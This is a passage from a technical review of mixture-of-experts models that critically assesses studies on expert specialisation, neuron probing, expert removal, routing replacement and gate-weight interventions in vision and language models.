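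Tangtartharakul and Storrs conclude that experts that seemed tuned to categories are actually tuned to shape, colour or texture. The table supports this clearly for expert 1, whose gate score is highest for animals but whose output is longest for fine patterns. The two measures differ less for the other three experts. Expert 3 favours animals and body parts on both, and for every expert the two measures share at least one dimension. In this model, the gate was a partial guide to what the experts respond to.

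The dimensions also explain at most 20% of the variation in output length, compared with about half of the variation in gate scores. This may be because the dimensions describe kinds of object, while graininess can be a property of a single photograph. That would fit the texture account, but it would also mean that the listed dimensions give only a limited description of the experts.

An expert can distinguish two categories even when its outputs for them have the same length, as when it outputs (1, 0) for deer and (0, 1) for trucks. Tangtartharakul and Storrs therefore trained simple classifiers on each expert's full output to distinguish pairs of categories. Every expert separated animate from inanimate categories, and separated categories within each group less well. The pattern of easy and hard pairs was very similar across experts, even though their longest outputs were for different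 pictures.

Part of that similarity may come from the shared blocks, which give all the experts the same features. Running the classifiers on those features would show how much the experts add. Overlapping training inputs may also contribute. In the 16-expert models, two altered copies of one picture went to the same pair of experts only 45% of the time, compared with 79% in the four-expert models. Several experts therefore had to learn to handle the same pictures.

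Sending every picture through every expert gives each expert many pictures that the gate would never send it in normal use. Training has not shaped the expert's response to these pictures, yet one of them may produce its strongest response. Some forced passes are unavoidable, because calculating how shifting weight from one expert to another changes the model's output requires both experts' outputs on the same picture. The most relevant pictures are those whose weights would change under a new condition, and the study did not single these out.

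### The division that recurred

The broadest division seen in routing also appears in what the experts compute. To see whether it recurs across training runs, Tangtartharakul and Storrs measured how far apart each expert's outputs were for every pair of the 1,854 pictures. They then grouped experts from all ten runs by how well these distances agreed, so the experts' numbering did not matter. Two groups fitted best, one responding most to animate, organic and irregularly textured things and the other to artificial, geometric ones. The same split was also the main one in the models with 8 and 16 experts.

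This is better evidence of a repeatable division than Ternovtsii and Bilak found in their language models, where the best-matching experts from two runs shared only about a quarter of the words they promoted. The two results are compatible because a coarse split can recur across runs while the finer roles vary.

The search for groups started at two, so it could not have found that all the experts were of one kind. The two groups differ in texture and shape as well as animacy. Given the deer example, an expert for "animals" could be an expert for irregular texture, and testing which it is would require pictures such as smooth animals and shaggy rugs. Tangtartharakul and Storrs caution that their results may not extend to large commercial models, where adding experts usually adds parameters.

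### Concepts in single neurons

For language models, *The Expert Strikes Back* examines the neurons inside experts. A neuron here is one entry of the vector that an expert computes between reading its input and writing its output. The study uses a method called sparse probing:

1. Collect 5,000 tokens, half of which have some property, such as being part of a LaTeX subscript.
2. Find the neuron whose average activation differs most between the two halves.
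3. Train a classifier to detect the property from that neuron alone, then repeat with the best 2, 4 and so on up to 64 neurons.

If a classifier does as well with one neuron as with 64, the concept is concentrated in that neuron. If it needs many neurons, the concept is spread across them, which researchers take as a sign that the neurons are polysemantic.

The researchers tested 58 concepts in six mixtures and six dense models. Single neurons in the mixtures often detected a concept almost perfectly. Single neurons in the dense models did noticeably worse, but the dense models caught up as the researchers added more neurons. OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters and uses 1 billion per token, outperformed a 7-billion-parameter dense model from the same family. Mixtures with sparser routing also scored higher. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts on each token, scored lower than Qwen3-30B,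 which runs a sixteenth. The researchers conclude that sparse routing makes neurons less polysemantic.

Parts of the method favour mixture-of-experts models, and favour them more as routing gets sparser. For each concept, the study reports only the best expert in the best layer. That expert is chosen from 1,024 in OLMoE and 6,144 in Qwen3-30B, while the larger dense model has only 32 layers to choose from. When scores are noisy, the best score among thousands will be higher than the best among 32, even if the underlying quality is the same.

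The scores are also noisier in sparse models because the researchers tested each expert only on tokens routed to it. If tokens were routed evenly across experts, each expert in Qwen3-30B would receive about 310 of the 5,000 tokens. A quarter of those, fewer than 80, would be left for testing, compared with 1,250 for a dense model.

Selecting tokens by routing can also upset the balance between tokens that have the property and tokens that don't. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert have the property, a classifier that always answers "yes" gets an F1 score of 0.95 without using any neuron. The study does not describe rebalancing the tokens afterward. In the published version of *The Expert Strikes Back*, the plot that compares mixtures by sparsity runs only from 0.90 to 1.00, so effects of this size could matter. One could check this by giving the dense models the same advantages, with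 thousands of random subsets of tokens and neurons to choose from.

Toy models provide independent support. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* compared a dense network with mixtures of the same total size and found that the mixtures stored fewer features per dimension, so the features interfered less. Interference fell further as the number of experts rose from 4 to 20. The share of experts active on each input stayed between 20% and 25%, so this comparison tests the effect of dividing a network into more experts rather than running a smaller fraction of them. However, the dense network reconstructed its inputs more accurately, which suggests that packing features together has benefits.

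The toy study also differs from the probes in what it measures, because it calls a representation monosemantic if its features do not interfere, even when single neurons respond to several of them. For example, an expert with two neurons can store one feature in the direction (1, 1) and another in the direction (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, so the features do not interfere, but both neurons respond to both features.

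### Clean neurons in mixed experts

The probing result is compatible with the evidence that each expert's routing depends on many unrelated features, because the two studies measure different things. Probing tests whether one neuron is enough to detect a concept among the tokens an expert receives. Lasy and colleagues looked at which features lead the router to select the expert. An expert in OLMoE has 1,024 neurons, so it could receive unrelated kinds of tokens and still have one neuron that detects preprocessor directives and another that detects herbs.

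Probing also doesn't establish that a neuron is monosemantic, meaning that it represents only one concept. It shows only that a concept can be read from that neuron. The LaTeX tokens in the study came from scientific papers, so the comparison tokens would contain hardly any recipes, and a neuron that responds to both subscripts and recipes would still pass the subscript test.

The studies disagree about whole experts. *The Expert Strikes Back* argues that an expert with clean neurons and a coherent set of inputs should perform one describable task. Its examples include an expert that closes LaTeX brackets and one that completes chemical names. Evidence from Lasy and colleagues undermines the premise that an expert's inputs are coherent.

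The researchers based each label on the 40 passages, out of about 62,500, where the expert's weighted output was largest. This can make the labels too narrow. One OLMoE expert was labeled as predicting verbs of achievement, but it mostly handled ordinary verbs after words such as "will" and "to", and the label picked out only one of ten test passages.

When Lasy and colleagues used this labelling method to predict OLMoE's routing, the average F1 score was 0.31, slightly below that of their simple token list. For 19% of the experts, the labels were so narrow that they scored zero.

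The labels did better in a test of what experts contribute to predictions. For 30 OLMoE experts, the researchers wrote sentences in which the label predicts both where the expert will run and which word it will promote. In "the elephant in the room", for example, the expert should run on the second "the" and promote "room". In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the target word. However, OLMoE runs only eight of its 64 experts per layer on each token, so almost any selected expert with a positive contribution would qualify. On sentences written for other experts, the expert was not selected about 80% of the time, compared with 87.5% under random selection. The labels therefore have some power to predict selection, but a top-eight ranking is weak evidence of the expert's particular task.

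An expert with unrelated inputs might still perform a single operation on them. Lasy and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that routers may group tokens by the processing they need. For example, preprocessor directives and herbs might both require the model to continue a list. Conversely, two tokens with identical router scores can get very different outputs from the same expert, because the expert reads the whole hidden state while the router, as Ye and colleagues showed, reads only a small part of it.

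### Words received and words promoted

*The Expert Strikes Back* also compares each expert's inputs and outputs on a common scale. The researchers grouped the model's vocabulary into clusters of related words. For each expert, they measured how far the mix of clusters among the tokens it receives differs from the layer's average. They then did the same for the words that the expert's output promotes, which they found by multiplying the output by the matrix the model uses to score the next word.

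In OLMoE, experts' specialisation in the words they promote rises sharply in the late layers. It is highest when the vocabulary is divided most finely, into 5,000 clusters. The researchers infer that late experts perform narrow tasks rather than cover broad domains.

Finer clusters tend to give higher scores regardless of what the experts do, which weakens this inference. Suppose a layer promotes "cat" and "dog" equally often and one expert promotes only "cat". The expert's score is zero with a single cluster for animals, but positive with a separate cluster for each word. Splitting a cluster never lowers this kind of divergence. The rise with depth is more informative. However, the researchers acknowledge that the method interprets outputs poorly in early layers, so part of the rise may reflect better measurement in later layers.

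### Unaligned functions

Another approach compares experts' functions without naming concepts. Liu (2026), in *Geometric Asymmetry in MoE Specialization*, uses the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how an expert's output changes when its input changes slightly:

J_i(x) = ∂E_i(x) / ∂x

Liu averages each expert's Jacobian over many inputs and calculates the cosine similarity between each pair of averages. If one expert doubles its input and another triples it, their Jacobians differ only in scale, so the similarity is 1. If one returns a two-dimensional input unchanged and the other rotates it by 90 degrees, the similarity is 0.

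Across three layers and two sets of text, the average similarity between experts was 0.03 to 0.09 in Mixtral and almost exactly 0 in Qwen1.5-MoE. This is good evidence that the experts are not near-copies of one another, which supports the function claim's requirement that experts compute different things. It is not evidence that the differences are useful, because untrained experts would probably look just as distinct. Two random matrices with a thousand rows and columns typically have a similarity within about 0.001 of zero.

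Averaging can also hide similarities or differences between experts. An expert whose output rises with its input on half the tokens and falls equally steeply on the other half has an average Jacobian of zero. Comparing two experts token by token, and only on tokens where the router might choose either, would test the function claim more directly.

Liu also compared the hidden states that reach each expert. Liu multiplied them by the gate weight, found the five directions in which the results varied most for each expert, and used the angles between these sets of directions to calculate a distance between each pair of sets. The distance is 0 when two sets coincide and about 3.51 when they are completely perpendicular. The average distances were between 2.06 and 2.69. For comparison, two sets that share two of their five directions and are perpendicular in the rest would be 2.72 apart. The inputs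 to different experts therefore partly overlap, even though the experts' local functions are nearly unaligned.

Some of the overlap is probably automatic. Tokens that an expert does not receive count as zeros in this calculation, so the direction that all hidden states share is likely to be prominent for every expert.

In a small three-layer model, Liu found that the average distance fell from 2.46 with top-2 routing to 0.48 when every expert ran on every token. The experts' Jacobians also became more alike. Liu attributes the difference to sparse routing, which is plausible, but much of the fall would result from the distance measure alone. If a gate gives eight experts a weight of 1/8 on every token, the weighted hidden states are identical for all eight and the distance is 0, whatever the experts compute.

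### Overlap and redundancy

Tian and colleagues tested whether the overlap in experts' inputs means that some experts are redundant in OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE. They ranked a token's selected experts by router score and again represented each expert by the main directions of its inputs. They then measured how much of the token's hidden state the next expert's directions explain beyond what the higher-ranked experts' directions already explain.

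The comparison can mislead if the higher-ranked experts are not held fixed. Tian and colleagues compared selected experts below first place with experts from a different set, each following its own higher-ranked experts. The selected experts looked worse in all 39 combinations of model, layer and rank. When Tian and colleagues kept the higher-ranked experts fixed and changed only the next one, the selected expert did better in all 39. The selected experts had looked worse in the first comparison because the experts ranked above them already covered much of the token.

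The selected expert's advantage over the strongest unselected expert was also smaller after its actual companions than after alternative ones. In DeepSeek-MoE, it explained 2.6 percentage points more of the remainder after its actual companions and 8.4 points more after alternative ones. Experts that run together therefore tend to cover the same directions rather than divide the hidden state into separate parts.

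Experts with similar inputs can still be useful together. Tian and colleagues kept the routing fixed, added the selected experts one at a time and measured the next-token prediction loss. Adding experts reduced the loss in 24 of 39 cases, and the other 15 were inconclusive. In layer 16 of OLMoE, adding the second expert lowered the loss by 0.091 and adding the eighth lowered it by 0.003, so lower-ranked experts contributed less. The Jacobians suggest that two experts can respond to the same input directions but produce outputs in different directions. Removing experts tests redundancy more directly than comparing their inputs.

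These results concern experts that run together on one token. The function claim also requires that the experts a model switches to in a new condition suit that condition, and their selection alone is weak evidence that they do. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) compares routers' choices with sampled alternatives for the same token and reports that, on difficult tokens, the chosen experts are rarely among the options with the lowest loss.

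## What happens when experts are removed or routing is altered

Logs of expert use, however long, cannot establish that a change in routing causes a change in behaviour. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts causal questions into three ascending levels. Association, written P(y | x), concerns what seeing X suggests about Y, such as whether a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Intervention, written P(y | do(x)), concerns what happens to Y when somebody sets X, as when a shop doubles a price. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case if X had been different. Pearl argues that evidence from a lower level cannot answer a question at a higher one. For example, old sales records don't show what doubling the price would do, because earlier price rises may have happened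 under different market conditions.

An expert can be used mostly on tokens the model predicts poorly and still improve those predictions. Suppose an expert runs mainly on rare technical words, and the model's loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct next token, measured in nats) averages 4 on those tokens and 2 elsewhere. If removing the expert raises the average loss on its tokens to 5, the expert was reducing that loss by 1 nat.

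Anyone with a frozen neural network can run it twice on the same input and change one thing the second time. This makes the effect of a change easier to study in networks than in people because, as Pearl points out, nobody can take a group who received a drug and see how the same people would have fared without it. The hard part is choosing a change that is relevant to the claim being tested.

### The dispute over attention weights

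In 2019, language researchers argued over a similar inference about attention weights. Attention layers in many networks at the time computed a weighted sum Σ αₜ · hₜ, where hₜ is the hidden state at word t and the weights αₜ add up to 1. A mixture of experts has the same form, with experts in place of words. People often presented the words with the largest weights as the reasons for a prediction.

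Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, altered the attention weights of trained networks and kept everything else fixed. One network correctly classified a film review as negative, apparently because of the word "waste". They found other weights that stressed "was" instead and gave the same prediction. For many texts, they could change the weights by nearly the maximum possible Jensen–Shannon divergence while moving the prediction by less than 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random often had little effect on the prediction.

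They also compared attention with gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to each word. On film reviews, the average rank correlation between the two was about 0.37 in recurrent networks, where each hidden state also carries information about the neighbouring words. It was about 0.65 in a simpler network whose hidden states each depended on one word. If many hidden states contain the same information, it matters less which one gets the attention weight, and the same should hold for experts that overlap.

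Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a network computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the network, so a trained network might never produce the weights that a researcher invents separately for each text. They added that finding a second explanation does not make the first one false.

Their own tests began with a baseline that weighted every word equally. On two news datasets this barely lowered the F1 score (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one), and they dropped both datasets, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On hospital notes about diabetes the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so learned attention weights did improve performance there.

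Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole networks to match the original predictions with different attention weights. They succeeded on all four remaining datasets, which supports Jain and Wallace. But a simple classifier that reads each word separately usually did worse with the new weights than with the originals. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the new ones. So the original weights carried information about which words matter, even though the network could have made the same predictions with different weights. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered weights in trained classifiers and reached a similar middle position, that attention predicts importance, but noisily.

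Equal weights are also a good first test for gates, one the volatility study did not include. If a researcher imposes other weights, they should be ones the gate might plausibly produce.

### Removing one expert at a time

People who compress mixture-of-experts models often delete the experts that the router uses least, assuming that these matter least. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether such statistics predict what happens when an expert is missing. They used OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which run 8 of 64, 4 of 60 and 6 of 64 routed experts per token, and four statistics:

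- utilisation rate, counted as selections;
- activation norm, a measure of how large the expert's activations are;
- the expert's average gate weight on the tokens it receives;
- the standard deviation of its activations.

For each statistic, they tested five layers per model, which makes 60 combinations, and used 200 token positions from Wikipedia text for each combination. At each position, they ranked the experts the router had selected by the statistic. They replaced the top-ranked expert's output with zero and recorded the rise in loss at that token, then did the same for the bottom-ranked expert. If the statistic is a good guide to an expert's effect on loss, removing the top-ranked expert should tend to raise the loss more. They summarised the paired differences with Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences.

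Engmann and colleagues required a t-test that was significant after correction for multiple testing and a consistent result from the Wilcoxon test, which is less sensitive to extreme values. None of the 60 combinations met this criterion, and all the effect sizes (d) were below 0.23. As a control, the researchers ranked the same kind of experts by their gate weight on the token itself. This ranking predicted the effect of removal in OLMoE's last layer (d = 0.231, p = 0.0013). If the differences were normally distributed, removing the expert with the larger weight would do more harm about 59% of the time.

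The contrast between the control and the four statistics is weaker than it appears. The control's Wilcoxon p-value was 0.019, above the corrected threshold of 0.01. Engmann and colleagues dismissed a very similar result as noise. In Qwen's last layer, the standard deviation of activations had a d of 0.222 and passed the t-test, but its Wilcoxon p-value was 0.036. Both results would fail the two-test rule if the corrected threshold were applied throughout.

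Of the 60 effects, 44 are positive, where chance would give about 30. The paper nonetheless describes their signs as inconsistent, as would be expected if there were no effect. Averaging the published figures over the 15 layers shows where the positive effects lie.

| Ranking | Average d | Range of d | Positive effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation rate | 0.03 | −0.13 to 0.16 | 10 of 15 |
| Activation norm | 0.06 | −0.10 to 0.16 | 14 of 15 |
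| Average gate weight when selected | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.13 | 8 of 15 |
| Standard deviation of activations | 0.06 | −0.10 to 0.22 | 12 of 15 |
| Gate weight on the token itself (control) | 0.08 | −0.11 to 0.23 | 13 of 15 |

The layers may not be independent, so these averages are only suggestive. Activation norm probably has an effect too small to detect with 200 tokens per layer. Even so, an effect of d = 0.06 would put the top-ranked expert ahead only about 52% of the time, too rarely to be useful for picking experts. The evidence for any effect of utilisation rate, the statistic that matters most here, is very weak.

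Utilisation rates can still be useful for compression. Leaving aside knock-on effects, the overall harm from deleting an expert is its utilisation rate multiplied by the average harm each time it would have run. Suppose that deleting either of two experts raises the loss by 0.01 nats on each token it would have processed. Deleting one that runs on 20% of tokens then raises the average loss by 0.002 nats per token, while deleting one that runs on 2% raises it by 0.0002. Engmann and colleagues leave open whether compression by these statistics works in practice, but they credit its successes to redundancy in the early layers, where deleting most experts would be about equally harmless. A second reason is that deleting a rarely used expert affects fewer tokens.

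One experiment demonstrated redundancy in OLMoE by removing several of a token's eight experts from a single layer, starting with those that had the largest gate weights. Removing seven of the eight raised the average loss by at most 0.083 nats in the five layers tested between 0 and 9, but by 0.431 nats in layer 15, the last layer.

These averages hide large differences between tokens. Even in layer 15, the median rise was below 0.02 nats, so losing the seven experts made little difference to the typical token. But for the worst-affected 5% of tokens, the rise was at least 2.6 nats, making the correct next token about 14 times less probable. An expert can matter a lot for a few tokens and very little for the rest, and comparing averages over 200 tokens is a poor way to detect this.

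Engmann and colleagues measured the loss only at the token where they removed the expert. In earlier layers, an expert's output can also influence later tokens through attention, so their figures miss any harm to those tokens. In the last layer, an expert's output affects only the prediction for the current token. This difference may help explain why OLMoE's last layer, layer 15, stands out, but it can't be the whole explanation, because gate weight predicted little in the last layers of the other two models.

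Their test concerns experts that compete for importance on the same token, so it provides little evidence about regime re-weighting. An expert's utilisation rate over all text could fail to predict its importance on a given token even if the model handled code well, for example, because it used that expert more on code. Testing whether such an increase has this effect would require measuring utilisation rates separately in each condition and intervening on the difference between them.

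### Replacing the router's choices

Altering the routing everywhere has much larger effects. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, replaced the routing rule in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 40 layers and runs 8 of 256 routed experts per layer on each token. Every replacement rule also ran eight.

| How the eight experts are chosen and weighted | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Rise | Rise on code |
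|---|---|---|---|
| Router's choices and weights | 6.64 | – | – |
| Router's choices, equal weights | 9.95 | 49.7% | 20.3% |
| Random draw in proportion to the router's probabilities | 27.22 | 310% | 135% |
| Random draw with all experts equally likely | 117.39 | 1,667% | 623% |

Chen and Yao conclude that which experts run matters about six times as much as how the model weights them. That factor depends on the scale, because perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so percentage rises in perplexity exaggerate large differences. Weighting the experts equally raised the loss by 0.40 nats, drawing experts in proportion to the router's probabilities raised it by 1.41, and drawing them fully at random raised it by 2.87. The second increase is 3.5 times the first, and the third is about 7 times the first. The order was the same in Gemma-4-26B-A4B, where the three changes raised perplexity by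 34.4%, 218% and 2,436%.

The changes also differ in size. The router spreads its probability across many experts, with the top expert receiving 4.6% on average and the top eight together receiving 18.2%. Once the model rescales the eight weights to add up to 1, the top expert has roughly a quarter of the total, and equal weighting reduces that to an eighth. Drawing experts in proportion to the probabilities changes much more, because a draw of eight would include only one or two of the top eight. A fully random draw would include one of them about a quarter of the time.

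Equal weights also preserve the experts' combined strength, which turns out to matter a great deal. Chen and Yao separated the two by running the k₁ top experts but dividing their probabilities by the sum of the k₂ largest:

wᵢ = pᵢ / (sum of the k₂ largest probabilities)

Normally k₁ and k₂ are both 8. With six experts and no rescaling (k₂ = 256), the weights added up to only about 0.16 and perplexity rose by 356%, more than when experts were drawn at random in proportion to the router's probabilities. So which experts are selected matters more than their relative weights, but the model depends heavily on the overall size of the weights.

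With the same adjustment, the model can skip the lower-ranked half of the experts it normally runs on each token, in every layer at once, with little loss of accuracy. Running only the top four and rescaling their weights to add up to 1 lowered accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark, by 4.65 percentage points. This rescaling gave each remaining expert a larger weight than it would have had in training. Setting k₂ to 16, which makes the weights smaller, reduced the loss to 0.35 points, too small to distinguish from zero with 2,000 questions.

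### How single experts can be dispensable when routing is not

These results are consistent, given what each intervention removes and what it leaves in place. Zeroing one expert in OLMoE removes one of the 128 expert outputs used to process a token (8 in each of 16 layers). The other seven in the layer still run, and the main hidden state passes through the layer unchanged. Experts that run together tend to cover the same directions of the hidden state, as Tian and colleagues found, so the remaining seven can often supply most of what the missing one would have added. Later layers may also correct part of the error.

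Random routing leaves no such backup. In Chen and Yao's model it replaces nearly all of the 320 expert outputs per token, so a token may have none of its usual experts left to cover for the others. It also adds outputs that training never shaped for such a token, whereas removing an expert only takes an output away. The next layer then receives a hidden state unlike those it was trained on, and its own random experts add to the error.

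Suppose that eight experts each output about 1 on a token and have weights of 1/8. Their combined output is 1, and zeroing one of them reduces it to 0.875. If eight other experts, which rarely receive such tokens, would output −2 on average, choosing those at random instead gives −2. The router's choice of experts therefore has a large effect here, even though removing any one of them has little.

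Because of this redundancy, a small effect from removing one expert does not show that the group is unimportant. The harm from random routing shows that a trained model needs suitable experts for each token, but not that it needs different experts in different conditions. A model that routed each word by the word alone, in the same way in news and in fiction, would also break under random routing. Nor does the harm show that the task required this particular division of work, since small models trained with very different routing designs reached nearly the same quality.

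### Experts with a measurable effect

Several studies have looked for individual experts that do affect the output. In *What Gets Activated*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) changed an expert's gate score by one unit before the softmax and measured how far the model's predicted distribution moved. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, adding 1 to the second expert's score raises its weight from 0.24 to 0.47. Hu and colleagues called the experts whose score changes moved the predictions most "driver experts". They separately identified "domain experts", which the router selects often and with confidence in a given domain.

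They then multiplied each group's scores by a factor such as 1.2 or 0.8. On a test of recognising emotions in television dialogue, lowering the drivers' scores reduced accuracy from 51.4% to 43.1% in Mixtral, from 60.8% to 51.5% in DeepSeek-MoE and from 61.3% to 50.3% in Qwen-MoE. Raising them increased accuracy by 3 to 5.5 points. On MMLU, changing the drivers' scores never moved accuracy by as much as one point.

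The emotion results are good evidence that the gate's scores affect behaviour. They are weaker evidence that the drivers are special, because Hu and colleagues report no comparison with equally many randomly chosen experts. Multiplying scores is also a problematic way to raise them, because multiplying by 1.2 raises a positive score but lowers a negative one, and the signs are arbitrary since adding the same constant to every score leaves the routing unchanged. On arithmetic problems, the accuracies after raising the drivers and after raising the domain experts are identical to four decimal places in all three models. The two groups may have contained the same experts there, or the table may contain an error.

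Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, used better controls on a narrower question. They gave a model prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and measured how much it preferred the correct answer (Virginia) to a wrong one (Milan). Adding noise to the words that name the subject weakened this preference. They then inserted the output of a layer's experts from the run without noise into the noisy run at the last token, and measured how much of the preference returned.

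In Qwen3-30B, layer 44 restored the most. Lu and colleagues next restored one expert at a time by adding

δ = g_clean · E(x_clean) − g_noisy · E(x_noisy)

where g is the expert's gate weight and E(x) its output, with g equal to zero if the router did not select it. One expert, number 69, accounted for about half of what the whole layer restored (51.4%). It did considerably better than the other active experts, although its advantage over an expert with a similar gate weight shrank from 0.46 to 0.19 when they scaled the two updates to the same size. They had chosen the layer and the expert on one set of 128 prompts and tested them on another, so the result does not come from picking a lucky winner.

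Restoring the expert had only a partial effect and never made the correct answer the model's top choice. In Mixtral, the expert chosen by the same procedure did worse than the other selected expert. Only the selected pair stood out, restoring more than other pairs did on average. A layer's causal effect can therefore come from a combination of experts, which a search for one responsible expert would miss.

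Expert 69 also shows that an expert can matter without its use changing. The router selected it on 116 of the 128 test prompts, so counting selections would hardly distinguish one fact from another. But inserting its update from a different fact restored nothing on average. The content of the expert's output, which varied from prompt to prompt, helped the model recall the right fact.

The effect of restoring an expert mixes two changes, which one can separate:

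δ = (g_clean − g_noisy) · E(x_noisy) + g_clean · [E(x_clean) − E(x_noisy)]

An expert's contribution can change because its routing weight changes or because the fixed expert responds to a different input. Regime re-weighting concerns only the change in weight. Lu and colleagues report the combined effect, so their finding supports the claim that an expert's contribution matters causally but doesn't show how much of the effect comes from routing.

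Ternovtsii and Bilak changed the routing itself in their small language models, whose experts are as simple as experts can be. Each has rank 1, meaning that it reads the hidden state along a single direction and writes along a single direction:

update = w · u · SiLU(v · h)

Here h is the hidden state, v is the direction the expert reads, u is the direction it writes, w is its gate weight, and SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function. One expert writes in a direction that promotes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier".

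Steering the model meant moving each token's position in the routing space towards the position of a chosen expert. Steering towards an expert for words about time raised the total probability of such words on all but one of 44 prompts, with a median increase of 321%. For a geographic expert, the median increase was 56%. These are relative changes, so a large increase can start from a small probability, but in one reported case the probability of time words rose from 0.17 to 0.49.

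Steering a token towards one expert shifts the token's representation, which also changes which other experts the router selects, so the result cannot be attributed to that expert alone. When Ternovtsii and Bilak steered towards two experts in the same layer, the effects interfered with each other, and the effect on time words fell from 567% to 41%. When the two experts were in different layers, most of the effect remained.

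Blocking or rewriting single experts has more specific effects. Blocking one expert for time words lowered the probability of those words by 33.7%, and blocking one for geographic words lowered their probability by 23.2%. Blocking experts for numbers and for connecting words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts. Replacing the direction that a geographic expert writes reduced geographic words by 45.8% and left unrelated prompts unchanged.

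Blocking randomly chosen experts had no effect, but this is a weak control because these models run about 12 of 1,024 experts per layer, so a random expert would usually not have run anyway. Blocking a different expert that the router had selected, the control that Lu and colleagues used, would be fairer. Rewriting the geographic expert shows more convincingly that an expert can have a specific effect. However, these models are small, and experts in large models have hundreds or thousands of neurons and can write in many directions at once.

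### Swapping gate weights between conditions

A direct test of regime re-weighting would run a frozen model on inputs from one condition with the gate weights from another. For an input x₁ from calm markets and a comparable input x₂ from turbulent ones, the effect of re-weighting on the turbulent forecast is

Σᵢ [gᵢ(x₂) − gᵢ(x₁)] · Eᵢ(x₂)

This is the normal forecast for x₂ minus the forecast with the calm weights imposed. If the model adapts by re-weighting, as the causation claim holds, imposing the calm weights should remove much of its advantage in turbulent markets. Pearl treats the general problem as mediation, which means working out how much of the effect of X on Y passes through a third variable. Here X is the market condition, Y is the forecast and the third variable is the set of gate weights.

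The swap should be run in both directions because the effects can differ. In the earlier example with experts that forecast r and 1.1r, re-weighting added 0.21 to the turbulent forecast. Imposing the turbulent weights on the calm input raises the calm forecast by only 0.07, from 1.01 to 1.08. The experts' forecasts differ more when r is large, so the same shift in weights changes the combined forecast more.

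Imposing gate weights from another input might also harm a model for reasons unrelated to the condition. A fair test would first measure the harm from swapping weights between two inputs from the same condition, such as two turbulent days, and then count only the extra harm from swapping across conditions. Swapping also addresses most of Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to invented weights, since the gate produced the imposed weights on a real input.

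In a language model, the researcher would have to match tokens as well, for instance by using the same word in a legal and a medical text. Swapping first only the selected experts, and then only their weights, would separate the two effects that Chen and Yao measured. The combined strength of the weights would have to stay the same, because Chen and Yao's results show how much damage changing it can do. The researcher would also have to decide whether to keep the original routing in later layers or recompute it, since a swap in one layer changes the hidden states that later routers receive.

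Chen and Yao's model would be a good subject for an experiment that swaps experts between tokens. For each layer, they listed the 64 experts used most on Wikipedia text and the 64 used most on code. The two lists shared only 16.4% of their members, compared with the 25% expected for random lists. Expert use therefore differs sharply between the two kinds of text, and the model depends on having suitable experts. The experiment would give a token in code the experts chosen for a matching token, either in Wikipedia text or elsewhere in code. If the experts from Wikipedia text did no more harm than those from code, the difference in expert use would not explain how the model handles code.

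## Whether models adapt by changing the gate or the experts

A frozen model's experts do not change, but developers often adapt models to new conditions through further training, which can change the gate, the experts or both. Comparing a model before and after that training directly tests whether its experts kept their functions.

Researchers can freeze the experts and train only the gate, as Rajabi and Salehi did with their LSTM experts, so that any change in behaviour comes from re-weighting the experts. They can freeze the gate and train the experts, which shows how well a model adapts without learning a new routing rule. Or they can train everything and measure how much each part changed. Training everything is the usual practice, but its results are the hardest to interpret.

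### Why a shift in use is not enough

Suppose expert A outputs 1, expert B outputs 3, and the gate gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. After further training, B outputs 4 and the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. A researcher who has saved both versions can combine the old gate with the new experts, or the new gate with the old experts.

| | Old experts (1 and 3) | New experts (1 and 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Old gate (0.9 / 0.1) | 1.2 | 1.3 |
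| New gate (0.2 / 0.8) | 2.6 | 3.4 |

The output rose by 2.2. Changing only the gate raises it by 1.4, and changing only the experts raises it by 0.1. The other 0.7 appears only when both change, because the gate moved weight to B, the expert that training altered. The gate weights alone do not show whether B changed. They would be the same if B still output 3, or if it now output 1.25, which would return the combined output to 1.2.

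Joint training makes such combinations likely. In a sparse model, an expert learns only from the tokens it receives. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (He, Ding et al., 2026) shows that an expert's expected number of updates is proportional to how often the router selects it. An expert that runs on 20% of tokens gets, on average, ten times as many updates as one that runs on 2%. Training therefore has the most opportunity to change the experts that gain use.

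Routing can change even when the router's parameters are frozen. Suppose a frozen router uses the first coordinate of the hidden state as expert A's score and the second as expert B's. If training in earlier layers moves a token's hidden state from (2, 1) to (1, 2), the top expert changes from A to B.

### Training only the router

*When Are Experts Misrouted?* describes an experiment that avoids these problems. The researchers trained only the final layer's router, which holds less than 0.001% of the parameters, in Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b.

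They did this because ordinary training tells the router little about experts it did not select. If C is the loss on a token, sⱼ the score of expert j, and y the layer's combined output, then for a fixed selection

∂C/∂sⱼ = gⱼ · ∇C · (Eⱼ − y) if the router selected expert j, and 0 otherwise

where ∇C is the gradient of the loss with respect to y. Training can thus adjust the weights of the selected experts, but it never compares them with the experts left out. The load-balancing loss does not help, because it depends on how often experts run and not on what they output.

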